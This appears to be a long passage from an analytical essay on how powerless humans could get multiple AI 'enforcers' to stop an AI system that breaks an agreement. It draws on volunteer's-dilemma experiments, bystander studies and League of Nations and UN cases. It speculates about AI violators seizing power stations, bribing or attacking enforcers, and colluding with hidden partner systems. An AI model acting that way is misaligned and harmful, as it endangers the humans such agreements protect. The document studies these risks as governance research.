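Small differences in each player's chance of contributing can still matter when everyone has to act. If six players decide independently and each has a 65% chance of contributing, the group has an 8% chance of success. If publicity raised each player's chance to 78%, the group's chance would rise to 23%. That would nearly triple the petitioner's chance of being protected, but it would still go unprotected about three times out of four.

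Self-interest can't explain the high level of giving with private knowledge. When the threshold was two, a player whose 30 cents completed the pair got back only 20 cents, so a purely selfish player would never have paid in, but 70% of players did. We can't assume an AI enforcer would be as generous as these people, who were playing for pennies. Publicity may also have had less effect on them because most were already willing to give.

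Of the players who knew that a threshold existed but that nobody knew what it was, 73% contributed. This is mildly encouraging for a petitioner, who may not know how many enforcers it takes to stop a violator.

In a harder game, everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, as when a plane can't leave until the slowest crew has finished. In *You better play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had pairs of players each choose a number from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned 13, and if both chose 1, each earned 7. A player who chose 7 when their partner chose 1 earned only 1. The experimenters advised some players to choose 7, and varied what each knew about whether their partner had received the same advice.

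Any advice helped, even when players weren't told what their partners knew. Under some conditions, to the researchers' surprise, advice that each player knew the other had received worked better than advice that was common knowledge. So private calls may sometimes be enough for two enforcers to coordinate. But Devetag and colleagues cite earlier experiments with repeated play in which effort in large groups always fell to the lowest level. An agreement that needs all ten enforcers would therefore be fragile even if each wanted it to work.

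### How people recognise a public event

An alarm creates common knowledge only if those who hear it recognise it as public. Common knowledge involves an endless series of statements about who knows what, which nobody can think through. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people instead reason through a few layers at most, and treat anything they openly witness together as known to all of them at every level.

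In the first of two studies, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, the two were gardening together when a car crashed in front of them. In another version, only Edward saw the crash, and Sally's roommate phoned to tell her that it had happened and that Edward had seen it. Readers of the public versions were on average 88% certain that Edward knew about the event. They were still 73% certain that he held a six-layer belief about Sally knowing that he knew that she knew, and so on.

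The researchers then asked whether Edward would be justified in believing a sentence with 18 such layers, which nobody could follow. For public events, 63% said yes, compared with 23% when only one character knew what the other knew. In the second study, 57 people saw cartoons of two security guards who saw a student spill coffee in a library. The 18-layer belief was accepted by 89.5% when the guards could see each other, but by only 17.5% when bookshelves hid them from each other.

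These results make it more plausible that a broadcast could coordinate enforcers without elaborate reasoning. They also show a consistent error in which some people saw common knowledge where there was none. De Freitas and colleagues admit that two of the three made a similar mistake when designing the second study. An enforcer prone to this error might notice a breach, wrongly assume that the other nine had noticed it too, and wait for them to act. An alarm would remove that danger by making the assumption true. But the studies asked people to judge what fictional characters knew, not to act on that knowledge, and AI systems may not use the same shortcut.

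### Naming who must act

When one enforcer is enough, a public alarm makes the enforcers unsure which of them will act, and the petitioner can remove that doubt by naming one. If a public alarm to ten enforcers names enforcer A, and the other nine expect A to respond, they do best by waiting and A does best by acting.

The private messages to merchants also made one person responsible, but they did so by letting that person assume nobody else knew. A public alarm that names one enforcer does the same without hiding anything. It also means that if nothing happens, the nine other enforcers know who failed to act.

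Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested how people settle on one punisher when nobody assigns the role. Their 252 students played in groups with one possible thief and either two or five possible victims. The thief could take 50 units from each victim, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. In some groups, any victim could do this for 25 units. In others, one "strong" victim could do it for 25, but the rest had to pay 35.

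When costs were equal, each victim punished the thief 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five, compared with theoretical predictions of 50% and 16%. If victims chose independently at the observed rates, the theft would go unpunished about a quarter of the time in either group size. The researchers found no significant difference between the two sizes in how often thefts went unpunished, which matches the pattern that *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* reports for such experiments.

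When costs differed, the strong victim punished 88% of the time in the smaller groups and 73% in the larger ones, and the others almost always left it to the strong one. In the last five of the fifteen rounds, the rates were 90% and 84%. A cost difference of only 10 units was enough to settle who should act, but the larger groups needed some practice, which enforcers facing a first serious breach would not have had.

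Przepiorka and Diekmann also describe an earlier field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present, but trained nurses were as likely to help as people who were alone. The victim did not call on anyone by name in either experiment, but the results show that an obvious difference between bystanders can serve the same purpose as naming one of them.

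A petitioner should therefore name the enforcer that the others already regard as best placed to act. If the alarm names enforcer B when everyone can see that enforcer A could do the job with half the effort, B may expect A to step in while A expects B to obey the alarm. Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that appointing a leader presupposes a legitimate authority, which a powerless petitioner may not have. The petitioner can do without that authority as long as each enforcer believes that the others will go by the name. They would believe this more readily if they had agreed on the name, or on a rule for choosing it, before any breach.

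Naming one enforcer is a mistake when the job takes three, because the one that acts loses 20 and gains nothing. If the petitioner isn't sure how many are needed, naming three is safer. Each will act if it expects the other two to act and thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all three are needed.

A named enforcer may also be unable to act. Suppose the job takes three enforcers, and each one named has an independent 10% chance of being out of order. Naming three gives a 73% chance of success, slightly worse than the 77% that an alarm naming no one could achieve if all ten enforcers were working. Naming four raises the chance to 95%. Each of the four still has a reason to act, because there is a 24% chance that exactly two of the other three will act, so that the job depends on the fourth. If the petitioner names five, the chance that exactly two of the others will act drops to 5%,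 and each would rather leave the work to the rest. Beyond one spare, it is better to keep reserves who are called only if someone fails.

### An order of succession

Reserves need to know when their turn comes. An agreement could set an order in which A responds first, B takes over if A has not acted within an hour, and so on down the list. This is not a complete solution, because a reserve gives the enforcer ahead of it a reason to hold back.

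Suppose one enforcer is enough, and ten take turns, each with an hour in which to act. An enforcer loses 20 by acting, and every enforcer loses 3 for each hour of delay. The tenth would act because nobody comes after it. The ninth would lose only 3 by waiting for the tenth, so it would wait. The eighth would lose 6 by waiting, so it would also wait. The same reasoning applies back to the fourth, which would lose 18 by waiting. The third would lose 21 by waiting seven hours for the tenth, so it would act. The first and second foresee this and do nothing, so help arrives after two hours, from the third enforcer, which was meant to be a reserve.

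Help comes later if delay harms the enforcers less. At a loss of 2 an hour, none of the first nine would act, and the petitioner would wait nine hours for the tenth. A violator that needed an hour to seize the power stations would have finished long before then.

A penalty for silence changes this. If an enforcer loses 3 for each hour of delay, leaving its turn to the next saves it 20 and loses it 3, so any penalty above 17 makes acting the better choice. Every enforcer would then act on its turn, so the first would act at once. But someone has to impose the penalty, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem.

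The enforcers could avoid this by paying a deposit in advance. Suppose each puts up 25, and any enforcer that misses its turn automatically forfeits the money to the backup that acts in its place. No enforcer then has to make a sacrifice to punish another, and the backup has an extra reason to respond. But the enforcers would have to trust whoever held the deposits, and a backup might be tempted to obstruct the enforcer whose turn it is in order to collect its deposit.

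A short deadline for each turn brings in the reserves sooner but gives the first enforcer less time to check whether the alarm is true. A rule could require an enforcer to answer quickly without requiring it to attack quickly. For example, the enforcer might have ten minutes to accept the task, decline it with a reason or ask for evidence, and the task would pass to the next enforcer only if the first stayed silent.

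### Who is responsible if nobody acts

"Diffusion of responsibility" also has a formal meaning, which concerns blame after the event. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call an agent responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when more than one agent is responsible. In their example, the United States Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, the President by signing it or Congress by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure and each can blame the other.

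Naumov and Tao studied procedures in which agents act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did. They proved that any such procedure that never diffuses responsibility is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, some agent will at some point be able to bring about any of the possible outcomes alone. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

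Ten enforcers acting in turn fail this test if each can end the breach alone, because all ten are responsible if none of them acts. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, explain why changing the order cannot help. If two agents could each have prevented a bad outcome when everyone acted at once, they can still do so when they act in turn.

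When the job takes three enforcers, the opposite problem arises. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a death row prisoner who petitions for clemency in a state where a board and the governor must both agree. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves innocent, neither is responsible in this sense, because neither alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. They call this a responsibility gap. If all ten enforcers ignored an alarm that required three, each could truthfully say that its own effort would not have been enough.

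An agreement could reduce the diffusion of responsibility by assigning each enforcer its own period. If only A may act in the first hour and only B in the second, then A alone is responsible for the first hour's damage and B alone for the second's. But if A did nothing during its hour, no other enforcer could help the petitioner. A petitioner in danger is probably better off when several enforcers are allowed to help, even though they would share the blame for failing to.

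The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous choices, such as a majority vote by paper ballot, which Naumov and Tao note avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. It also doesn't predict what enforcers will do, since ten that are all responsible may all act, and a single responsible one may not care. Blame affects a self-interested AI system only if the blame has consequences, such as the loss of a deposit. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a procedure for diffusion or dictatorship is computationally hard in general. A simple plan can still be checked, because ten enforcers that each either act or wait have only 1,024 combinations of choices.

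### A responder that fails, takes a bribe or is the violator

The strongest objection to naming a responder is that the violator then knows whom to bribe. If only A will act, and A earns 80 for acting, the violator can stop the rescue by offering A a little more than 80. With an order of succession, bribing A only delays the rescue by an hour. To be certain of stopping it, the violator must pay all ten enforcers more than 80 each, or more than 800 in total. A violator that gains 1,000 from the breach can still afford this, but a deposit of 25 raises each enforcer's price to at least 105 and the total to at least 1,050, which is more than the breach is worth.

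The violator can block enforcement more easily when the job takes three enforcers. If the petitioner has named exactly three and there are no reserves, the violator has to buy off only one of them. If any three of the ten can do the job, it has to buy off eight.

The named responder could also be the violator or secretly on its side. An agreement can bar an accused system from answering an alarm against it, but hidden partners are harder to exclude. Suppose two of the ten enforcers are secretly helping the violator. If the petitioner names one enforcer at random and has no reserve, the rescue fails 20% of the time. With one reserve, also chosen at random, it fails only if both partners are chosen, which happens about 2% of the time. With two reserves, at least one of the three is certain to be honest.

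These figures assume that enforcers fail nearly independently, which is untrue of copies of one model. The list should therefore move to a differently trained system as early as possible, even if another copy of A could respond faster.

A violator could also attack the named responder instead of bribing it. One defence is a draw in which each enforcer learns privately whether it has to act. The nine that aren't chosen can wait because they know another enforcer has to act, but the violator doesn't know which one to attack. After the deadline, the organiser would publish the result, so that a chosen enforcer that hadn't acted would lose its deposit and the next could take over. Keeping the name secret puts less pressure on the chosen enforcer, because nobody can press it to act before the deadline, and the defence works only if the violator can't see or rig the draw.

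## How people and states have answered calls for help

A bystander may be less likely to help when others could, yet a victim may be no worse off in a crowd. For example, if a lone bystander helps half the time, three bystanders leave the victim worse off only if each helps less than 21% of the time (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019, *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*). Psychologists have mostly measured how willing each bystander is to help, but a petitioner needs to know the chance that anyone will help.

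### A seizure over the intercom

The best-known experiment followed newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and done nothing. Later research cast doubt on the story. Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a room for what seemed to be a group discussion of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only his microphone was on, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. Some students believed nobody else was listening, some that one other person was, and some that four others were.

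| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that bystanders decide independently, which Darley and Latané also assumed in their own estimates. Each student was far less likely to act when four others seemed to be listening, but a victim with five such bystanders would have had almost the same chance of help by the end of the seizure as a victim with one.

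The victim would have waited longer with a group, though. Darley and Latané calculated that lone bystanders would have helped about half of victims within 45 seconds, and groups of five would have helped none. A petitioner facing a fast violator would be in the same position as a victim in that first minute. These estimates come from only two groups of 13 students. Eleven of those who thought they were alone reported the seizure before it ended, compared with four of those who thought that four others were listening.

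The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves. An AI enforcer might have no such conflict, so some of the delay seen in people may not occur in AI enforcers.

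In one version of the seizure experiment, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students who heard him still reported the seizure themselves, although Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment on theft suggests that people leave a job to whoever is best placed to do it. Five people are too few to settle the question, but a petitioner should not assume that the other enforcers will leave the job to an obvious expert unless they have agreed to.

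### When a group is safer than one person

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, an attacker was present or the risk to the helper was physical. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more arousing. Other bystanders can also provide physical support. An AI enforcer may not feel arousal, but it could well be more willing to confront a violator alongside others, as in the assurance game.

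The figure of −0.35 describes individual bystanders. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) uses data from the same review to compare a victim's chances of getting help from a lone bystander and from a group. The chances were better with a lone bystander in 32 of 80 studies and with a group in the other 48. Groups tended to be safer unless a lone bystander would have helped more than about 80% of the time. Campos-Mercade warns that part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, because groups would also look worse in a study where lone bystanders happened to help unusually often.

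His explanation is that some people would never help, even if nobody else could. In the ten-enforcer example, suppose a share γ of enforcers value a remedy at 100 and would lose 20 by acting, while the rest don't care and never act. Each enforcer knows γ but not which of the others care. A petitioner that can reach only one enforcer, chosen at random, gets help with probability γ.

With ten enforcers, the result depends on γ, the probability that each one cares. If γ is below about 16%, an enforcer that cares sees more than a 20% chance that none of the other nine does, so it always acts. At a γ of 10%, the petitioner gets help 65% of the time, compared with 10% from a single enforcer. Above 16%, caring enforcers start relying on one another to act, and the petitioner's chance of help stays at 83% however high γ rises. Ten enforcers are therefore safer for the petitioner than one, unless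 the petitioner can find one that is more than 83% likely to care.

Campos-Mercade tested this idea with people who each had €10 and could pay €3 to give someone else €5. In an earlier round, each person had been the only one who could help. In pools where all six people had paid in that round, the recipient was 18 percentage points less likely to get the money with two potential helpers than with one. In pools where only one of the six had paid, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get it with two. Leaving the work to others thus does the most harm when enforcers all know one another to be well disposed towards humans, and that is when a petitioner has the most to gain from naming a responder.

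Whether bystanders can see one another also matters. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) corrected a small arithmetic error in a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida. When bystanders knew about one another but were in separate places, an estimated 89% of groups helped, compared with 82% of lone bystanders. When they could see or talk to one another, groups helped less often than lone bystanders overall, although adding more people made no clear difference. People who can watch each other may take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

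Stalder also looked at three studies of requests for help sent by email or over the internet, which are probably the closest everyday equivalent of an alarm. As the number of recipients rose, each one was less likely to help, but the sender was more likely to get help from someone.

Staged emergencies rarely involve violence. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, uses surveillance footage of 219 real street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1, so if a victim had an 80% chance of help, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 91%. Intervention rates did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

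This is good evidence that crowds do not usually stand and watch. But Philpot and colleagues counted anything from a calming gesture to pulling an attacker away as an intervention, and some of the conflicts were only heated arguments. Their figures also do not measure how often the interventions worked. Earlier estimates of the intervention rate, based on police files or on observers in bars, ranged from 11% to 74%.

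Who the victim is may matter more than how many people are watching. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 2005 experiment by Mark Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United supporters, who had just written about their love of the team, saw a jogger fall. They were more likely to help if he wore a Manchester United shirt than if he wore a plain one or the shirt of Liverpool, a rival club. When the researchers instead got supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general, the supporters helped a man in a Liverpool shirt as readily as one in a United shirt, but were still much less likely to help a man in a plain shirt. AI enforcers might likewise readily help other AI systems but be much less likely to help humans.

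### Volunteer's dilemmas played for money

In an emergency, it is hard to know what a bystander stands to gain or lose. Economists can fix these payoffs in a laboratory, and their results also favour larger groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but those groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices.

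Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | 3 | 15 | 39 | About 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered when it cost €5 | 31% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Volunteered when it cost €8 | 20% | 11% | 23% | 18% |

Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one. In equilibrium, about 79% of groups of 15 would have no volunteer at a cost of €8. So the earlier warning that ten enforcers would usually all abstain when each would lose a lot by acting may be too pessimistic, at least if they behave like people. But there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

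These large groups succeeded, but at great expense. In the group of 92 that played at the higher cost, about 17 people each paid €8 when one payment would have been enough. A similar response among AI enforcers could mean 17 separate attacks on one violator, and the damage from each might add up.

In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) found even more unnecessary volunteering in a real job. They paid more than 2,000 online workers to check comments for hate speech, then asked for one volunteer per team to check another 30. If anyone volunteered, everyone on the team received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought someone else was likely to, which is the opposite of free riding.

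Team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the payment. An enforcer that sees protecting humans as worthwhile in itself might therefore respond to an alarm however many others had heard it, while one that acts only for its own benefit would have more reason to leave the work to others.

Delay is easier to measure in Campos-Mercade's waiting game, where a victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. The share of bystanders who chose never to help rose from 25% when they were alone to 29% in pairs and 35% in groups of four. Yet the share of victims who got help also rose, from 75% with one bystander to 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of bystanders seemed unwilling to help under any circumstances, so the chance that a group of four consists entirely of such people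 is below 1%.

The victims' average wait also fell, from 5.6 seconds with one bystander to 3.2 with four, although this difference could be due to chance. But immediate help became less common. With one bystander, 61% of victims got help at once, compared with only about a third of those with two or four. For a petitioner that could lose everything in the first second, one willing enforcer would be better than four that might each wait for another.

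In an experiment by Fromell and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, seven people had £10 each and an eighth had nothing. In the control version, a computer picked one of the seven at random and carried out that person's decision about how much to give the eighth. In the bystander version, it picked among those who had offered something, so the eighth got nothing only if all seven refused.

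The share of people who offered money fell from 44% in the control version to 33% in the bystander version, and the average offer fell from £1.44 to £0.90. But the recipient's chance of getting something rose from 44% to 94%, and the expected amount rose from £1.44 to £2.55. Most of this gain comes from the bystander rule giving the recipient seven chances instead of one. The recipient's chance of getting something would have been lower than in the control version only if fewer than about 8% of people had made offers. Free riding does not explain the lower rate of giving very well, because people who gave nothing expected fewer others to give than donors did.

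These results would be reassuring if AI enforcers differed from one another as people do. A large human group benefits from having a few unusually generous members and a few who volunteer by mistake. If the five bystanders in the seizure experiment had been copies that always made the same choice, each with a 31% chance of helping, the victim's chance of help would have been 31% instead of 84%. Such copies might reason their way to a better rule, as Hofstadter hoped, but they could not rely on one of them being kinder than the rest. Also, one helper was enough in nearly all of these experiments, so they provide little evidence about a violator that only several enforcers could stop.

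### Ethiopia, 1935–36

In some ways, states resemble AI enforcers more than passers-by do, because there are few of them and some are very powerful. A state that ignores a call for help may be waiting for others to act, in which case it would have acted if no other state could. Or it may have too little interest in the remedy to act even if it were the only state able to.

Ethiopia was a member of the League of Nations, whose Covenant required members to break off trade with any member that went to war in violation of it. Ethiopia appealed to the League in January 1935, after a clash with Italian troops at Walwal, and again as Italy prepared for war. Italy invaded in October. Within days, the League's Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant, and nearly all the member states, about 50, agreed.

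Britain and France led the response. From November, League members banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying its goods. But they did not ban oil sales, and Britain let Italian troopships use the Suez Canal. In December, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Newspapers revealed the plan and the public outcry forced Hoare to resign, but no oil embargo followed. Italy captured Addis Ababa, the capital, in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

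Doubts about what other states would do contributed to this failure. In February 1936, League experts estimated that an oil embargo could work within about three and a half months, but only if the United States, which was not a League member, did not raise its oil sales to Italy above their normal level. Britain also feared that Italy might attack its fleet and doubted that France would fight alongside it. These are the worries of players in an assurance game, and firm promises might have eased them.

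Competing interests probably mattered more. Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany, which they could have lost by imposing sanctions strong enough to save Ethiopia. When Haile Selassie, Ethiopia's emperor, addressed the League in June 1936, he argued that its promises to all small states were at stake. Small states had good reason to fear being next, like the second group in Weingast's model. But the outcome depended on the great powers, which had much less reason to think they could be next.

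### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded Iraq's withdrawal the same day and banned nearly all trade with it four days later. In November, the Council authorised the use of force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. A coalition of more than 30 states began bombing two days after the deadline and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

The United States led the coalition and provided most of its troops. It was by far the strongest member and had a large stake in the outcome. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and the Iraqi army was on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more. Saudi Arabia could easily imagine being invaded next, so it let the coalition use its territory.

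Everyone could see which state was best placed to lead, so there was little risk that each would wait for another. Other governments, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, also covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the United States spent on the war. In the ten-enforcer example, this would be like each of the nine that wait giving 2 points to the one that acts. The enforcer that acts would then lose 2 points instead of 20 and end up with 98, the same as the others.

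Kuwait was much better placed to get help than a powerless petitioner. It had a seat at the UN and a great deal of money abroad, and its oil mattered to the states that rescued it. None of the Security Council's five permanent members vetoed the response, though a veto would have been much more likely a few years earlier, during the Cold War. Even with these advantages, Kuwait spent almost seven months under occupation.

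### Rwanda, 1994

About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda in April 1994, when extremists from the Hutu majority began to massacre the Tutsi minority. The extremists killed roughly 800,000 people in about 100 days. The peacekeepers' commander, Roméo Dallaire, had told UN headquarters in January that an informant suspected a plan to exterminate Tutsi. Once the massacres began, peacekeepers, aid workers and journalists reported them to the world.

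Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day of the 1994 genocide, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent. On 21 April, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force to 270. In May, it approved a force of 5,500, but by late July only about 550 troops were in the country. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for UN missions, but none agreed to send any.

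There is little sign that a powerful state would have intervened in Rwanda even if it had been the only one able to, although the situation resembled a volunteer's dilemma in that governments approved the mission and then left others to supply it. France, Belgium and Italy sent soldiers in April to evacuate foreigners, then withdrew them. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in one battle in Somalia six months earlier and had no comparable stake in Rwanda. On 1 May, a US Defense Department paper warned that a finding of genocide might commit the government to do something. Officials who avoided the word for that reason were trying to avoid an obligation to act, not waiting for another state to step in.

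Some African governments were willing to send troops but lacked vehicles and equipment, which richer states were slow to provide. A rescue therefore needed at least two kinds of contributor, and an alarm that persuaded only the governments offering troops was not enough.

Accounts of what was happening also differed. Rwanda's government, which was accused of the killings, held a seat on the Security Council that year and so helped decide how to answer the alarm. Its representative presented the killings as part of a civil war. France led a separate force of about 2,500 into Rwanda in late June, but many observers distrusted its motives because it had armed the Rwandan government. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army with the greatest stake in stopping the genocide, ended most of the killing by winning the war in July.

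### How much waiting explains

States seem to have failed to help Rwanda mostly because they lacked interest, and Ethiopia mostly because they had competing interests. Waiting for others made both failures worse, mainly after states had agreed on a response and somebody had to carry it out. Naming a responder at that stage might have helped by making clear whose troops had to go. But being named would not have given Britain a reason to risk losing Italy's support, and a louder alarm would not have given the United States a stake in Rwanda.

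Three famous cases can't show how often alarms succeed, and they differ in much more than the size of the rescuers' stakes. AI enforcers also might not face some of the pressures these governments did. Newspapers and voters brought down Hoare, and the deaths in Somalia made American leaders cautious, but an AI enforcer might have no voters to answer to and no soldiers to lose. It might also respond in seconds, whereas the coalition took months to assemble. On the other hand, the victims in all three cases were the same species as their potential rescuers, and even that didn't save most of them in Rwanda.

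### Petitioners outside the room

Ethiopia and Kuwait could speak for themselves as states. The League also received petitions from people who had no state to represent them, which is closer to the position of a powerless party appealing to AI enforcers. After the First World War, Poland, Romania and several other countries signed treaties that protected their ethnic and religious minorities. Members of a minority could petition the League, but it treated their petitions only as information. Only a member of the League's Council could formally raise a breach.

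Accusing another government was unpleasant and could harm relations with it, so each member of the League of Nations Council had reason to leave the task to others. In 1920, the Council dealt with this by assigning each petition to a committee of its president and two other members, which made specific members responsible for responding. No state had to volunteer, and the accused government could not easily treat the inquiry as a hostile act by one rival.

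The committees worked in private and usually tried to negotiate with the accused government, which could answer the petition in writing. The petitioners were not parties to the case, so they had no right to attend or reply. From 1925, the Council also barred the accused state, its neighbours and any state whose people shared the minority's ethnicity from sitting on the committees. This made the committees more impartial, but it excluded the governments most likely to care about the minority. Only a small fraction of petitions reached the full Council.

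People in the League of Nations mandates, former German and Ottoman territories that other states governed under the League's supervision, had to send their petitions through the government that ruled them, which added its own comments. A commission of experts then advised the League's Council, but it did not hear petitioners in person. In 1926, the commission raised the possibility of hearing some of them, and the governments that ran the mandates objected. In 1928, the Samoan leader Olaf Nelson travelled to Geneva to support a petition that about 8,000 Samoans had signed against New Zealand's rule, but the commission refused to hear him.

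Petitions to the League of Nations Council could work when the rule was clear and the Council had to consider them. A 1922 treaty between Germany and Poland allowed members of minorities in Upper Silesia to petition the Council directly. Franz Bernheim, a Jewish store employee who had lost his job there under the Nazis, did this in May 1933. Germany conceded that its anti-Jewish laws could not override the treaty and suspended them in its part of Upper Silesia. The protection lasted until the treaty expired in July 1937, and Jews in the rest of Germany never had it.

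## Whether enforcers believe the alarm

The calculations so far assume that the breach is real and that every enforcer knows it. A public petition makes it common knowledge that somebody complained, but the complaint may be false. Ten enforcers may all hear it, and each may still doubt it or expect the others to doubt it.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. An alarm that consists only of words fits this description. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The company wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call her claim self-signaling, because she wants the company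 to believe it only if it is true. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it either way, the company learns nothing from her claim.

Whether enforcers can believe the alarm depends partly on what the humans would gain or lose from enforcement. If the accused AI system ran the humans' hospitals, stopping it would hurt them too, so they would want enforcers to act only after a serious breach. Enforcers that knew this could believe the alarm. But if the humans wanted the system's land, they might raise the alarm whether or not it had broken the agreement.

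Many petitioners would fall in between, wanting help only when wronged but more of it than the enforcers would choose to give. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this position can still convey rough information, by indicating which of several ranges the truth lies in.

For example, suppose the severity of a breach is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The enforcers want their response to match the severity, the petitioner wants it 10 points stronger, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. At most two messages are then credible, "minor" for a severity below 30 and "serious" for anything above. The enforcers respond at 15 to the first and 65 to the second, the averages of the two ranges. A petitioner with a breach of severity 20 would ideally get a response of 30, so it truthfully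 reports "minor" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If the petitioner wanted only 5 extra points, three messages could be credible, and if it wanted 25 or more, none could. An agreement that gave the petitioner ten grades of alarm would therefore gain little from most of them.

Enforcers might also ignore all alarms. The petitioner would then have no reason to raise alarms only for real breaches, and if it raised them at random, the enforcers would be right to ignore them. This is always an equilibrium of cheap talk, but Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely end up in it, because they start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

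Publicity can change whether enforcers believe an alarm. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience may make a speaker more or less honest with the first. A petitioner might exaggerate its losses in a private letter to an enforcer, but be more careful in public if its trading partners would leave when they heard it was ruined. The same fear might lead it to play down a real disaster.

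### How often the alarm is true

Suppose a breach occurs in 2% of periods and always leads to an alarm, but the petitioner also raises the alarm in 10% of the other periods, through error or deceit. In 1,000 periods there are 20 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 17% of alarms are genuine.

Suppose an enforcer can end a breach alone and knows that no other enforcer will act. It gains 100 by ending a real breach and loses 20 by acting, whether or not the breach is real, so it should act only if the alarm is more than 20% likely to be genuine. At 17%, acting would lose it about 3 on average, so it ignores every alarm, including the 20 true ones.

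If the petitioner halves its false alarms to 49, an alarm is genuine about 29% of the time and the enforcer gains about 9 on average by acting. The enforcer breaks even at 80 false alarms, or about 8% of the periods without a breach. So a modest improvement in accuracy can take the petitioner from no protection to full protection by this enforcer.

Doubt does more damage when any one of ten enforcers could do the job. If the alarm has a 29% chance of being true, the expected benefit of acting when everyone else ignores it falls from 100 to 29, so the loss of 20 from acting rises from 20% of the benefit to 69%. By the earlier formula for the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that all ten abstain after a real breach then rises from 17% to 66%.

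In the assurance game, an enforcer has to believe both the petitioner and the other enforcers. Using the earlier payoffs, and assuming that nobody minds if an enforcer stays out of a sanction against an innocent party, joining pays only if

(chance that the alarm is genuine) × (chance that the sanction succeeds) > 0.4

An enforcer that thinks the alarm is 29% likely to be genuine will not join the sanction, even if it is sure the others will. One that thinks the alarm is 50% likely to be genuine will join only if it is more than 80% confident that the sanction will succeed.

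The opposite danger arises if enforcers lose 50 for staying out of any successful sanction, justified or not. Each enforcer then does better by joining whenever the chance of success is above 40%, whether or not the alarm is true. All ten might punish an innocent AI system while privately doubting the charge, because each expects the others to join in.

### Complaints instead of patrols

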